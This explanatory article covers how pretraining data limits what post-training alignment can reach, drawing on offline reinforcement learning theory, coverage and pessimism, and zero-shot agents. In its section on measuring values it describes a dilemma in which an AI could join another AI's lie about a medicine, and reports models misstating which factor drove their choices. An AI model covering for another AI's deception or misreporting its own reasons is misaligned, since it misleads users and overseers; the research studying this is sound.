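# How pretraining data limits the values that later alignment can give an AI system

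## Training on recorded behavior first and on values second

Developers train large language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a developer trains a neural network to predict an enormous collection of text, such as web pages, books, computer code and forum arguments. The passages aren't labeled as good or bad conduct. In the second, post-training, the developer trains the same network to behave in chosen ways, such as answering the question, telling the truth and refusing to help with a poisoning. Some agents that play games or control robots go through the same two stages, with recordings of play or movement in place of text.

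The first round of training produces the base model. In any situation, the base model assigns a probability to each thing that could come next, polite or rude, honest or dishonest, and these probabilities make up its behavior prior. Post-training starts from this prior, and the question is how far the prior limits where post-training can end. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) dispute what they see as an unstated assumption in most work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), that pretraining leaves a model more or less neutral and later training shapes its values.

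### Prediction as imitation

This section uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents acting step by step. At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, which leads to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every state. A trajectory is the ordered record of states and actions produced by following a policy for a while. Normally a reward also scores the steps. Without rewards, trajectories are just logged behavior, which shows what someone did but not how good it was.

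The simplest way to learn from such a record is behavior cloning, which adjusts a policy until the recorded actions become as probable as possible in the states where they occurred. Predicting text is a special case of this, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, explain. The state is the text so far. The action is the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, and the new state is the old text with that token added at the end. So a language model is a policy, and the probability it gives to a whole response y, made of tokens a₁ to a_H, after a prompt x is a product:

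π(y | x) = π(a₁ | x) · π(a₂ | x, a₁) · … · π(a_H | x, a₁, …, a_{H−1})

Pretraining trains a network to maximize the sum of the log probabilities it assigns to each token in the collection, given the tokens before it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) equates this objective with behavior cloning, which trains a model to imitate recorded behavior.

That objective has no term for whether a continuation is kind, true or legal. If nine forum posts in ten answer an insult with an insult, the best predictor gives the insulting reply a probability of about 0.9, and a network that gave it 0.1 would do worse. Rohatgi and colleagues restate a theorem that if a network is flexible enough to represent the true frequencies, its probabilities converge on them as the training data grows. Training pushes real networks toward the same frequencies, but they can't represent all the text on the internet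 exactly, so the match is looser and small errors can accumulate over a long response.

Pretraining usually involves no reward. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes an exception, in which the model reasons before each prediction and earns a reward when its guess matches the actual next token. But the reward depends only on the match, so the model earns as much for correctly predicting a cruel sentence as a kind one.

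### The stages in order

Dividing training into two rounds is a simplification. The best descriptions of the full sequence come from the makers of fully open models, who release their data and code as well as the finished network. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's pipeline. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from the chipmaker AMD with the stages in the same order.

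| Stage | Training material | Amount for Instella-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General text, math and code | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected math, code, science, reasoning and instructions | about 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents, then more math and code | about 214 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | about 2.9 million examples |
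| Preference optimization | Pairs of a better and a worse response | 150,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with an automatic check | 29,800 prompts |

Midtraining has no agreed definition. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use the word for a phase before post-training that adds specialized material to the mixture while keeping general text. *OctoThinker* (2025) lists preparation for post-training among the purposes of midtraining. Developers therefore put some chosen behavior into a modern base model's training data before they start on values, so the model does not simply reflect the web. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into their midtraining mixture, and AMD's pretraining data already includes text in the style of demonstrations.

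Supervised fine-tuning is the first stage of post-training. The developer collects prompts with responses worth copying and trains the network to make those responses more probable. Unlike pretraining, this stage uses text that someone picked, but the arithmetic is the same, which is why *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats both stages as mainly imitation.

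Preference optimization works from comparisons. For each prompt there is a chosen response and a rejected one, and neither has to be perfect. The comparisons need not come from people either: each of AMD's pairs sets the output of a large model against that of a much smaller one. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, set out the main methods. One of them first trains a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, and then trains the language model to maximize

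E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score, and the expectation E is taken over responses that the language model produces. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty stops the model from learning to produce nonsense that scores highly, but it also makes the objective favor staying close to the starting model. Direct preference optimization, the other common method, doesn't use a separate reward model but keeps the reference model.

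In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the network writes its own responses, a program or a reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored better than the rest. For Instella-MoE, Liu and colleagues drew eight responses to each of 64 prompts at every step, for 1,400 steps, and rewarded responses that obeyed checkable instructions. The network has no example responses to copy at this stage, so if none of its eight responses to a prompt contains the desired behavior, training cannot reinforce that behavior for that prompt at that step.

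The order is less strict for frontier models. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its R1 model with fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then more fine-tuning on the best outputs so far, and then reinforcement learning again.

Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days training the base version of their largest model and about 9 on post-training, little of which concerned values in the everyday sense. Tice and colleagues, who reused the Olmo 3 recipe for assistants, count 150,000 safety examples among 2.15 million demonstrations, and 26,000 among 270,000 preference pairs. A short stage can still change behavior substantially, so the longer one doesn't necessarily have more influence. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38,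 and it came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps.

### What counts as a value

A number like that 0.38 depends on a decision about what to count. Researchers have made the decision in several ways.

One way to measure a model's values is to look at its choices in dilemmas. In a scenario from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an AI discovers that another AI has overstated how well an experimental medicine works. It can report this, which serves truthfulness, or join in the lie to protect children who will die without the medicine. The researchers gave each model 3,000 dilemmas, counted every choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action, and ranked 16 values with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Tice and colleagues use a simpler test of 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned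 option, and measure how often the model picks the misaligned one.

Another method is to record stances on contested questions. Bhatia and colleagues asked a model 550 questions on 11 topics, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as support, neutral or oppose. They defined the model's "value" on a topic as its average probability of taking each stance.

A third method is to examine the reward model instead of the assistant. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) scores every token in the vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier test of this kind compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one that started from Google's Gemma ranked versions of "Love" highest, while the one that started from Meta's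 Llama ranked "Freedom" highest. The reward model is used to train the assistant, so these results are only indirect evidence of what users see.

None of these methods shows an inner motive. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) cataloged the values in some 308,000 conversations with Claude. They define a value as a normative consideration that appears to influence a response, and they judge this from the responses, not from claims about what the model is like inside.

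In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy and safety, and fitted a simple statistical model to the choices. The statistical model predicted about 80% of new choices, so the choices were far from random. But the attribute a language model named as decisive was the one that best explained its choice only about 61% of the time.

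The results also depend on how values are measured. Chiu and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between the values that two models ranked highly when asked directly and the values that their choices favored. Both models ranked privacy 14th out of 16 values when asked, but their choices placed it first. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports that priorities shifted across ten models between an abstract questionnaire and concrete conflicts. Economists can check people's stated preferences against real payments, but *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) points out that such checks have no direct analogue for a language model, since they need a respondent with something at stake.

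Values can also be hard to measure in base models. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 model configurations, 15 of them base models, on whether their ratings of single responses predict their later choices between those responses. Eighteen configurations gave too few usable answers to test, and all ten that passed had been through instruction training. A base model may have a value and still fail to answer a multiple-choice question about it in the right format, so any comparison of values before and after post-training has to account for such failures.

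Here "value" means only a tendency in a model's responses that a stated test reliably detects. Even a reliable measurement doesn't show where the tendency came from. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, reports that Claude expresses more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigor in English and Russian. The company doesn't yet know why, but names pretraining data as one possible source.

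### Three ways to be bound, and an example

"Pretraining bounds the values that alignment can reach" can mean three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

The claim that pretraining data limits later alignment can mean that there is a hard limit. Alignment training could not produce some behaviors from the pretrained model, just as adjusting brightness and contrast cannot restore the colors in a black-and-white photograph.

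A limit can mean that the system can learn a behavior, but only with a lot of training. An adult can learn Finnish, but it takes years, and it takes English speakers longer than Estonian speakers.

The limit can also be a bias. The later training could in principle reach its goal, but it tends to end up nearer to where it began, much as haggling over a used car tends to settle near the asking price even though both sides can name any figure.

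If pretraining sets a hard limit, more training of the same kind never helps. If it only makes alignment harder, the amount of training needed increases as the wanted behavior gets rarer in the base model. To test whether pretraining leaves a bias, researchers can give two different base models identical post-training and check whether they still differ. A bias can look like a hard limit if training stops too early. All three results also depend on the training method, since a few demonstrations may be enough to teach a behavior that reinforcement learning never finds. Each later section states which of these three interpretations its evidence supports.

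A small made-up case helps to keep them apart. Someone shows a base model a business plan and asks for its opinion. The plan depends on a license that this person cannot get. Suppose there are only four possible responses:

| Response | Base model's probability |
|---|---|
| A: praises the plan | 0.90 |
| B: praises the plan and mentions "some risks" | 0.099 |
| C: explains the license problem clearly and kindly | 0.001 |
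| D: does the same, and estimates the chance that it sinks the plan | 0 |

C and D are the two best responses, but only C is in the base model's support, the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. Everyone agrees that moving the model from A to B is easy. C raises the question of how much training a rare response needs, while D raises the question of whether pretraining sets a hard limit. If the finished assistant still reverted toward A when nobody was checking, that would be a case of bias. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use the word coverage for how much probability a pretrained model places on good responses, including rare ones like C. The arithmetic for all four responses is in the discussion of how much probability a behavior needs.

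D can have a probability of zero in the model even if people occasionally respond that way. If people gave that response once in a thousand such conversations, a record of 500 conversations would have about a 61% chance of containing no instance of it, and a model that copied the recorded frequencies would then give D a probability of exactly zero. Actual language models turn scores into probabilities with a function that never outputs an exact zero. For them, D stands for a response so improbable that no practical amount of sampling would produce it.

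## What a fixed dataset lets a learner find out

The simplest use of a log is to copy it. If every recorded response also had a score, a learner could instead pick out rare good responses and ignore the common bad ones. Offline reinforcement learning is the study of how to find a good policy this way, from a fixed dataset and without trying anything new. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems among its possible uses, since an algorithm that experiments on real patients or students may harm them.

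Each record in such a dataset holds a state, the action someone took, the reward that followed and the next state. Pretraining data lack the rewards, so the offline learner has an easier problem than a pretrained model does. If a learner can't determine from a log with rewards whether some behavior is good, it can't do so from the same log without them.

### Measuring coverage

Let μ(s, a) be the probability that a record shows action a in state s. A policy that someone might want to use would visit the same pairs of states and actions in different proportions. Its state-action occupancy gives those proportions:

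d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · P(state s and action a at step t, when following π)

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.9, the first three steps have weights of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, and the weights of all steps add up to 1.

The concentrability coefficient of a policy is the largest ratio between its occupancy and the data:

C^π = max over all s and a of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

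Suppose a good driver spends 2% of the time braking gently on ice, and such braking makes up 0.01% of the records. The ratio for that pair is 200, so the coefficient is at least 200. If the data contain no gentle braking on ice, the coefficient is infinite. Its smallest possible value is 1, when the data come from the policy one hopes to learn.

Single-policy coverage means that this coefficient is reasonably small for one good policy, usually the best one, whose coefficient researchers write as C*. All-policy coverage means that it is reasonably small for every candidate policy. For driving, single-policy coverage requires records of good driving, while all-policy coverage also requires records of bad driving, such as driving into a river.

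That requirement is often too demanding. In Go, some strategy can reach almost every position, as Che (2025) notes in *A Tutorial*, so even data spread evenly over all positions give a coefficient that grows with the number of positions. Jiang and Xie describe an extreme case, a tree in which every sequence of choices leads somewhere different. With two actions and 30 steps, there are 2³⁰ paths, over a billion. However the data are divided among them, at least one path has a coefficient of at least a billion.

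Older guarantees for offline learning nevertheless assumed all-policy coverage, because the algorithms took every estimate at face value.

### Pessimism, and the action nobody tried

Taking logged data at face value causes trouble even when there is only one state and the learner picks an action with an uncertain reward. Researchers call this setup a multi-armed bandit, after slot machines. The obvious rule is to choose the action with the highest average reward in the log.

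Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show how this goes wrong. In their example, the best action always gives a reward of 0.5 and makes up most of the log. Each of the other actions gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of these appears only once in the log, its average has a 25% chance of being 1. With 20 such actions, each appearing once, at least one will almost certainly have an average of 1, and the rule will choose it. They prove that the rule can lose nearly 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the best action makes up more than 90% of a long log.

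The remedy, called pessimism, is to subtract a penalty from each action's average recorded reward. The penalty is smaller for actions with more records. The result is a lower confidence bound, which the true average very probably exceeds. The learner then chooses the action with the highest lower bound.

A short derivation shows why this helps. R(a) is the true average reward of action a, L(a) is the lower bound on that reward, a* is the best action and â is the chosen action. The loss is R(a*) − R(â).

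1. The true average of the chosen action is at least its lower bound, so the loss is at most R(a*) − L(â).
2. The chosen action has the highest lower bound, so L(â) is at least L(a*), and the loss is at most R(a*) − L(a*).

So the loss is at most the amount by which the learner underestimates the best action. This bound doesn't depend on how well the log covers the other actions, so all-policy coverage isn't needed. Jiang and Xie, who give this argument, add that a* need not be the best action. The same steps work for any decent action with plenty of records, so the learner does about as well as that action even if the best one is missing from the log.

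Here is a made-up log of 1,000 records, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of 1/√n for an action with n records:

| Action | Records | Average reward | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.6 | 0.033 | 0.567 |
| B | 100 | 0.7 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| C | 0 | none (counted as 0) | 1 | −1 |

The learner chooses B, although the log has nine times as many records of A. With only 9 records of B and the same average, the penalty would be 0.333 and the lower bound 0.367, so the learner would choose A. It needs at least 57 records of B to choose B. It never chooses C, because Rashidinejad and colleagues set the average to 0 and the penalty to 1 for an action with no records. C's true average reward might be 0.95, but a log ten times as long would not help the learner find this out if the people whose choices it records still never chose C.

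For a learner restricted to this log, C is out of reach, while B needs only 57 records to be chosen. The penalty also biases the learner toward the actions that appear most often in the log, and a larger penalty makes this bias stronger. A penalty of 1/√n is lenient, since a standard inequality guarantees only that each true average exceeds its lower bound with a probability of at least 86%. Rashidinejad and colleagues use √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)), where k is the number of actions and δ sets the tolerated chance of error. With three actions and δ = 1/1,000, the lower bounds become 0.530 for A and 0.491 for B, so the learner chooses A over B. With no penalty, the rule is the same as the gullible rule, and as the penalty grows without limit, it becomes plain imitation of the most common action.

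Practical algorithms often get a similar pull by penalizing the gap between the learned policy's probabilities and those of the policy behind the data, much like the KL penalty in post-training. Jiang and Xie call this a weak restraint. The penalty uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so the ratio itself can become enormous before the penalty does. (Agents trained on wrong rewards, in the discussion of agents pretrained on recorded behavior, show how strong the pull of the data can be.)

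Whether to choose C also depends on which worst case the learner guards against. The rule above maximizes the worst-case reward. A learner can instead minimize the worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best available action, and Jiang and Xie point out that this can lead to a different choice. In the example, the reward could be anywhere from 0 to 1 for C and from 0.6 to 0.8 for B. Always choosing B risks a regret of 0.4, if C's reward turns out to be 1. Choosing C a third of the time and B otherwise limits the worst-case regret to about 0.27. The learner chooses C only as a hedge, since the log still contains no evidence about it.

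The limit on what a learner can find out comes from the dataset being fixed. A learner that can try a missing action for itself can find out its reward in a few dozen attempts. Post-training by reinforcement learning allows new attempts, so a gap in the pretraining data doesn't by itself put a behavior out of reach of the whole training process. The gap becomes a lasting obstacle only if the pretrained model practically never tries the behavior.

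### How many records one good policy needs

Rashidinejad and colleagues worked out how fast the loss falls as the log grows. In a bandit, C* is 1 divided by the best action's share of the log. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the pessimistic rule's loss is at most √(C*/N) with N records. They also prove that when C* is 2 or more, no rule can guarantee a loss below that order. Reaching a given loss therefore takes ten times as many records when the best action makes up 1% of the log as when it makes up 10%, and halving the loss takes four times as many.

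For problems with many steps and S states, they prove corresponding results:

| | Expected loss, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic algorithm, at most | √(S · C* / ((1 − γ)⁵ · N)) |
| Any algorithm in the worst case, at least | S / ((1 − γ)² · N) + √(S · (C* − 1) / ((1 − γ)³ · N)) |

Neither figure can exceed 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible total reward. Single-policy coverage is therefore enough for learning when the learner can keep a separate estimate for every state, and the number of records needed grows in proportion to C*. At γ = 0.99, the algorithm's guarantee requires about 10,000 times as many records as the lower bound. Rashidinejad and colleagues expect a better penalty to close this gap. The two results also leave a gap for data that are almost, but not quite, from an expert. If C* is infinite, the lower bound on loss rises to the order of the largest possible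 loss, and no algorithm can guarantee a useful result in the worst case.

At the other end, C* = 1 means that an expert produced all the data. Only the S/N term of the lower bound is left, so the loss falls much faster as N grows. The remaining loss comes largely from situations the expert never encountered during data collection.

Imitation is hard to beat on such data, but it can fail badly on a log that is only mostly good. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove this for a learner that copies the most frequent action in every situation. For any C* between 1 and 2, there is a problem in which its loss stays at least C* − 1, however long the log is. With C* = 1.2, that is a permanent loss of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This happens because bad actions can be rare overall but still be the majority in certain situations. Similarly, a collection of mostly polite conversations could contain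 mostly rude ones about a particular subject, such as parking.

### When someone chooses the reward afterwards

All of this assumes that the reward is specified from the start. Pretraining happens before anyone has specified one, so the data must cover more. If a delivery robot's logs show only trips between the kitchen and the lobby, they cover the best policy for delivering to the lobby very well. But if the building's manager later wants deliveries to the roof, the logs don't cover the best policy for that task at all. Single-policy coverage means covering the best policy under one particular reward, so a dataset meant to serve any later reward has to cover the best policy for each possible reward.

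Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, formalized this as a problem with two phases. In the exploration phase, an agent moves around an environment for a number of episodes and records states and actions, but sees no rewards. In the planning phase, it can no longer move. It is given a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and must compute a nearly optimal policy from its records.

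For every state and every step, Jin and colleagues' algorithm sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else. It then runs an ordinary learning algorithm until it has policies that get there about as often as any policy could. To collect the data, it repeatedly picks one of these policies at random and records a complete episode. It skips states that hardly any policy can reach, because they can't add much to any reward. For the remaining states, Jin and colleagues prove that no policy visits them more than 2·S·A·H times as often as they appear in the data, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, that limit is 400,000, which is large but finite and applies to every policy.

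The price is in the number of episodes. To get within ε of the best possible reward:

| Task | Episodes, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| One reward, known in advance | S · A · H² / ε² |
| Every possible reward, chosen afterwards: at least | S² · A · H² / ε² |
| Every possible reward, with their algorithm | S² · A · H⁵ / ε² |

An agent that doesn't know the reward needs S times as much data, where S is the number of states in the environment. With 1,000 states, it needs 1,000 times as much. For example, one action might lead to any of 1,000 rooms. If the agent knows which rooms are rewarded, it only has to estimate the average reward after taking the action. If someone may later decide to reward any combination of rooms, it has to estimate the probability of reaching each one.

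How far this carries over to pretraining is debatable. Jin and colleagues' agent explores on purpose, whereas the people who wrote the web weren't trying to cover anything, so web text may lack the coverage that the algorithm guarantees. On the other hand, the lower bound assumes that any reward might come up. Jin and colleagues leave open whether a single reward, fixed in advance but hidden during exploration, would still require the extra factor. Developers of assistants want a fairly narrow range of behavior, which may put them closer to that open case. The extra factor also comes from having to learn where actions lead, which is trivial for a model writing a single response. The point about the roof does carry over, since data that suit one goal perfectly may have nothing to offer for the next.

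### Structure, shared features and joined trajectories

The lower bounds describe the hardest problem in a large family, and most problems have some structure that a learner can use. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, a paper from 2020, extends the two-phase approach to environments where a list of numerical features describes each state and action. Jiang and Xie explain that if d such features fully determine how actions lead to new states, some dataset always has a coefficient of at most d times the number of actions for every policy, however many states there are. The tree with its billion paths is the opposite extreme. Even when such a dataset exists, the one a learner is given may have a higher coefficient.

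Features can even lead the learner to choose action C, which has no records. Suppose the three actions are doses of a medicine, with 10 milligrams for A, 20 for B and 30 for C, and the benefit rises in a straight line with the dose. Then the averages of 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B imply 0.8 for C. The uncertainty about A and B carries over to C, so with 100 records of B, the lower bound for C is only 0.567, and the learner still picks B. But with 400 records of B and the same average, the lower bound is 0.650 for B and 0.667 for C, so the learner picks C.

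For straight-line models like this one, what counts is coverage of features instead of states. Jiang and Xie replace the largest ratio between visits with

max over all directions u of (uᵀ Σ_π u) / (uᵀ Σ_D u)

where Σ_π and Σ_D are matrices that describe how the features spread out under the policy and in the data. This figure can be finite even when the ordinary coefficient is infinite. It takes records that vary along every combination of features the policy uses, but not records of every action. Everything then depends on whether the straight line is true. If 30 milligrams is an overdose, the learner has confidently chosen the worst action of the three.

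A learner can also join pieces of different trajectories. Suppose one traveler's log runs from home to the station, and another's runs from a hotel to the station and on to the airport. Nobody in the data went from home to the airport, but a learner can plan that trip by combining the two logs. The concentrability coefficient allows for this because it depends only on how well the data cover each state and action, not on whether they contain the whole route. Methods that reweight complete trajectories don't have this advantage. Jiang and Xie show the difference using a problem with one state and two actions, logged by someone who chose at random. For a policy that always takes the same action, the coefficient is 2, but the ratio used to reweight a complete trajectory doubles at every step and exceeds a million after 20 steps.

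Joining only works if the current state contains everything that matters for what comes next, so that how the state was reached makes no difference. Jiang and Xie note that the advantage disappears when the learner has to treat the entire history as the state. This is true of a language model, because its state is the text so far, and two different openings never lead to the same text. Possible texts therefore form a tree of the kind that rules out all-policy coverage. A model can still combine what it learned from different documents, but only because the network processes similar texts in similar ways. Language models therefore need their own measures of coverage, and these involve the question of how much probability a behavior must already have.

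### When good coverage is not enough

Relying on similarity creates another difficulty. When there are too many states for a table, the learner uses a set of candidate functions, such as all those a given neural network can represent, to estimate the value of an action in a state. This value is the total reward to expect from then on. One might hope that it is enough for the data to cover every policy and for the set to contain the correct value function, a condition called realizability. In ordinary supervised learning, realizability is generally enough under suitable coverage.

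*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proves that a learner can need an impractical number of records even when the data cover every policy well and the correct values are among its candidate functions. In the paper's family of problems, there are two actions, every policy has a concentrability coefficient of at most 16, and the learner has two candidate functions, which always include the correct values of every policy. Any algorithm still needs a number of records that grows at least with the cube root of the number of states. With 10¹⁸ states, deciding between the two functions takes at least on the order of a million records.

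The construction works because the log includes states that no policy can reach, and these produce misleading correlations with the states that matter. Foster and colleagues also proved a version in which all the data come from states that real policies visit. In that version, the number of records has to grow either as a power of the number of states or exponentially in the coefficient or the length of the task. These are purpose-built worst cases, so we can infer little from them about how a typical network does on typical data. But they show that broad data and a capable enough network are not always sufficient.

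Most proofs fill the gap by assuming a stricter condition called Bellman completeness. Many algorithms estimate values in rounds. In each round they compute, for every record, the reward plus the current discounted estimate for the next state, then fit a new function to the results. Completeness means that the target function in each round is always in the set of candidates. Without it, the estimates can grow without bound even with unlimited data, perfect fitting and a one-parameter set that contains the right answer, a 1996 result that Jiang and Xie restate. A larger network may not help, because adding a single function to the set can destroy completeness, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) notes that a richer set can violate the condition more severely.

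Che collects the results on which conditions let some algorithm succeed with a manageable number of records, mostly for values that are linear in known features:

| Condition on the functions | Coverage | Must the data be complete trajectories? | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They include every policy's values | Features | No | No |
| They include every policy's values | All policies | No | No |
| They include every policy's values | All policies | Yes | Yes |
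| Bellman completeness | All policies | No | Yes |
| Features determine rewards and next states linearly | One policy | Yes | Yes |

Covering a single good policy can also fail on a much smaller scale. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Additional Covering Distributions* (Mao, 2023) gives an example with four states, which we can picture as rooms in a row, in the order 4, 3, 1, 2. The agent starts in room 1. Going right to room 2 earns 1 per step from then on. Going left twice, to room 4, takes longer but earns slightly more per step, and the two routes are worth exactly the same. The data cover only rooms 1 and 2, so they cover one of the best policies completely, and the learner has the correct values there. Those values are equal for left and right in room 1, so the agent may well go left. In room 3 it has no information, turns back, and moves between rooms 1 and 3 forever, earning nothing.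 Mao shows that the problem goes away if the data cover all the best policies instead of one.

Some methods need only one covered policy and weaker conditions on the functions, but they require more data or give weaker results. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* does this with two sets of functions, one containing the right values and the other the right ratios between visits and data. According to Jiang and Xie, the number of records needed then grows with 1/ε⁶ instead of the usual 1/ε², so halving the error takes 64 times as much data instead of four times.

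## Agents pretrained on recorded behavior without rewards

In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent first trains on a log of states and actions that contains no rewards. It then receives a reward and must produce a good policy for it without practice or further training. Language models also learn behavior first and goals later. The agents here are mostly simulated robots, so their tasks have exact scores and researchers can decide what goes into the log. They can change only the log and measure which later goals the agent can still serve.

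### One log for many goals

An agent can prepare for an unknown reward by learning where its actions lead, since that doesn't depend on what anyone will want later. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, build on a method that does this, called forward-backward representations. It starts from the successor measure, which counts how often the agent will visit a state s′ if it takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. Later visits count for less:

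M^π(s, a, s′) = Σ_t γ^t · P(the agent is in s′ at step t + 1)

For any reward r, the value of the action is then

Q(s, a) = Σ over s′ of r(s′) · M^π(s, a, s′)

The reward appears only in the second formula, so the agent can learn M from a log without rewards. The difficulty is that M depends on the policy, and the best policy depends on the reward. The method therefore learns a whole family of policies π_z, where z is a list of numbers that stands for a task. It works like this:

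1. A forward network F reads the current state, an action and z. A backward network B reads a state that the agent might visit later. Each outputs a list of numbers as long as z.
2. Pretraining adjusts the networks until F(s, a, z) · B(s′), the sum of the products of matching entries, equals M divided by the share of the log spent in s′. It does this by comparing neighboring steps. The predicted visits from one state should equal the visit to the next state plus γ times the predicted visits from there.
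3. Pretraining draws many values of z at random, and for each one it trains π_z to choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.
4. When someone reveals a reward, for example by scoring up to 10,000 states, the agent computes z as the average of r(s) · B(s) over those states. It then follows π_z.

The last step works because multiplying F by that average gives the sum in the formula for Q. A made-up robot shows the arithmetic. It can be in the kitchen or on the roof, its log spends half the time in each, and γ is 0.9. B outputs (1, 0) for the kitchen and (0, 1) for the roof. The robot is now in the kitchen:

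| Reward of 1 per step for being | z | F for staying | Value | F for going up | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | (0, 0.5) | (2, 18) | 9 | (0, 20) | 10 |
| In the kitchen | (0.5, 0) | (20, 0) | 10 | (18, 2) | 9 |

For the roof task, going up now is worth 10, and waiting one step reduces that value by 1. For the kitchen task, the same networks rank these actions in the opposite order. With only two states, the result is exact. A real robot has far more states than z has entries, so the agent handles some rewards only approximately.

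By the end of 2024, such an agent could take instructions in words. *RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gave a simulated walking robot instructions such as "do lunges" and "crawl like a worm". A video model generates frames showing the described behavior, and the system replaces each frame with the most similar observation from the robot's own log. Without further training of the policy, it then computes the z whose policy should visit those states about as often as the edited video does. The procedure can also start from a video of a different body, such as a YouTube clip of a person. The robot can combine its experiences in new ways, but every state in its target comes from the log.

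### What the log has to contain

*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) tested how much it matters why a log was collected. Its framework, ExORL, collects a log without rewards, adds the rewards of a chosen task afterwards, and trains an agent offline. This is easier than the zero-shot problem because the agent trains on the rewards of its task.

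Researchers compared two logs for Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. One recorded an agent learning to stand. The other recorded an agent with no task, whose algorithm tried to cover as many different states as possible. The researchers then trained new agents on each log to stand, walk, run and flip. With an ordinary algorithm without pessimism, agents trained on the exploratory log scored 106% higher on average than those trained on the standing log.

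Task-directed logs fail worse when the new task overlaps less with the old one. Yarats and colleagues also tested agents that explored while pursuing a task. A log from learning to stand while exploring was good enough for walking, which requires standing. For a simulated cheetah, a log from learning to run forward while exploring failed for running backward, which involves quite different states.

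In another test, Yarats and colleagues kept the log at a million records and varied the share of exploratory data. With 25%, the ordinary algorithm did nearly as well on the new tasks as with 100%. Algorithms that stay close to the recorded behavior did not benefit in the same way, because most of that behavior served a different goal. In these cases the task-directed log came close to a hard limit for offline learning, but someone who could still change the data could easily remove that limit.

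More exploration isn't always better, though. For a robot arm that had to reach a target, random movement produced a better log than any of the eight exploration algorithms, which spent much of their time moving the arm outside its workspace.

Ordinary logs rarely contain much exploration, because the controllers in a factory or power station do much the same thing every day. Jeen and colleagues therefore tested forward-backward agents on small and narrow logs. The agents did badly because training repeatedly selects the action with the highest predicted value, even if the log doesn't contain that action, and the data can't correct an overestimate for a missing action. The predicted values rose as the logs got smaller and worse, while the agents' real scores were low.

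In one demonstration, Jeen and colleagues removed every leftward movement from the log of a maze. The remaining records were enough to solve two tasks, but the ordinary agent overvalued the missing movements and solved neither. The researchers then added a form of pessimism they call conservatism. During pretraining, a penalty lowers the agent's highest predicted action values and raises the predicted values of recorded actions. The penalty applies across all the sampled tasks because it isn't yet known which one will matter. The conservative agent solved both tasks.

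Across 17 tasks with four simulated robots, the average scores (leaving out the top and bottom quarters) were:

| Log | Ordinary agent | Conservative agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full log, from an algorithm that seeks unfamiliar states | 389 | 390 |
| Full log, from random movement | 111 | 131 |
| All three full logs together | 256 | 267 |
| 100,000 records from each of the three | 99 | 148 |

Cutting the logs to 100,000 records lowered the ordinary agent's score by 61%, and conservatism recovered just under a third of that loss. Conservatism couldn't make up for content missing from the logs. Nearly every method did poorly on the small log of random movement.

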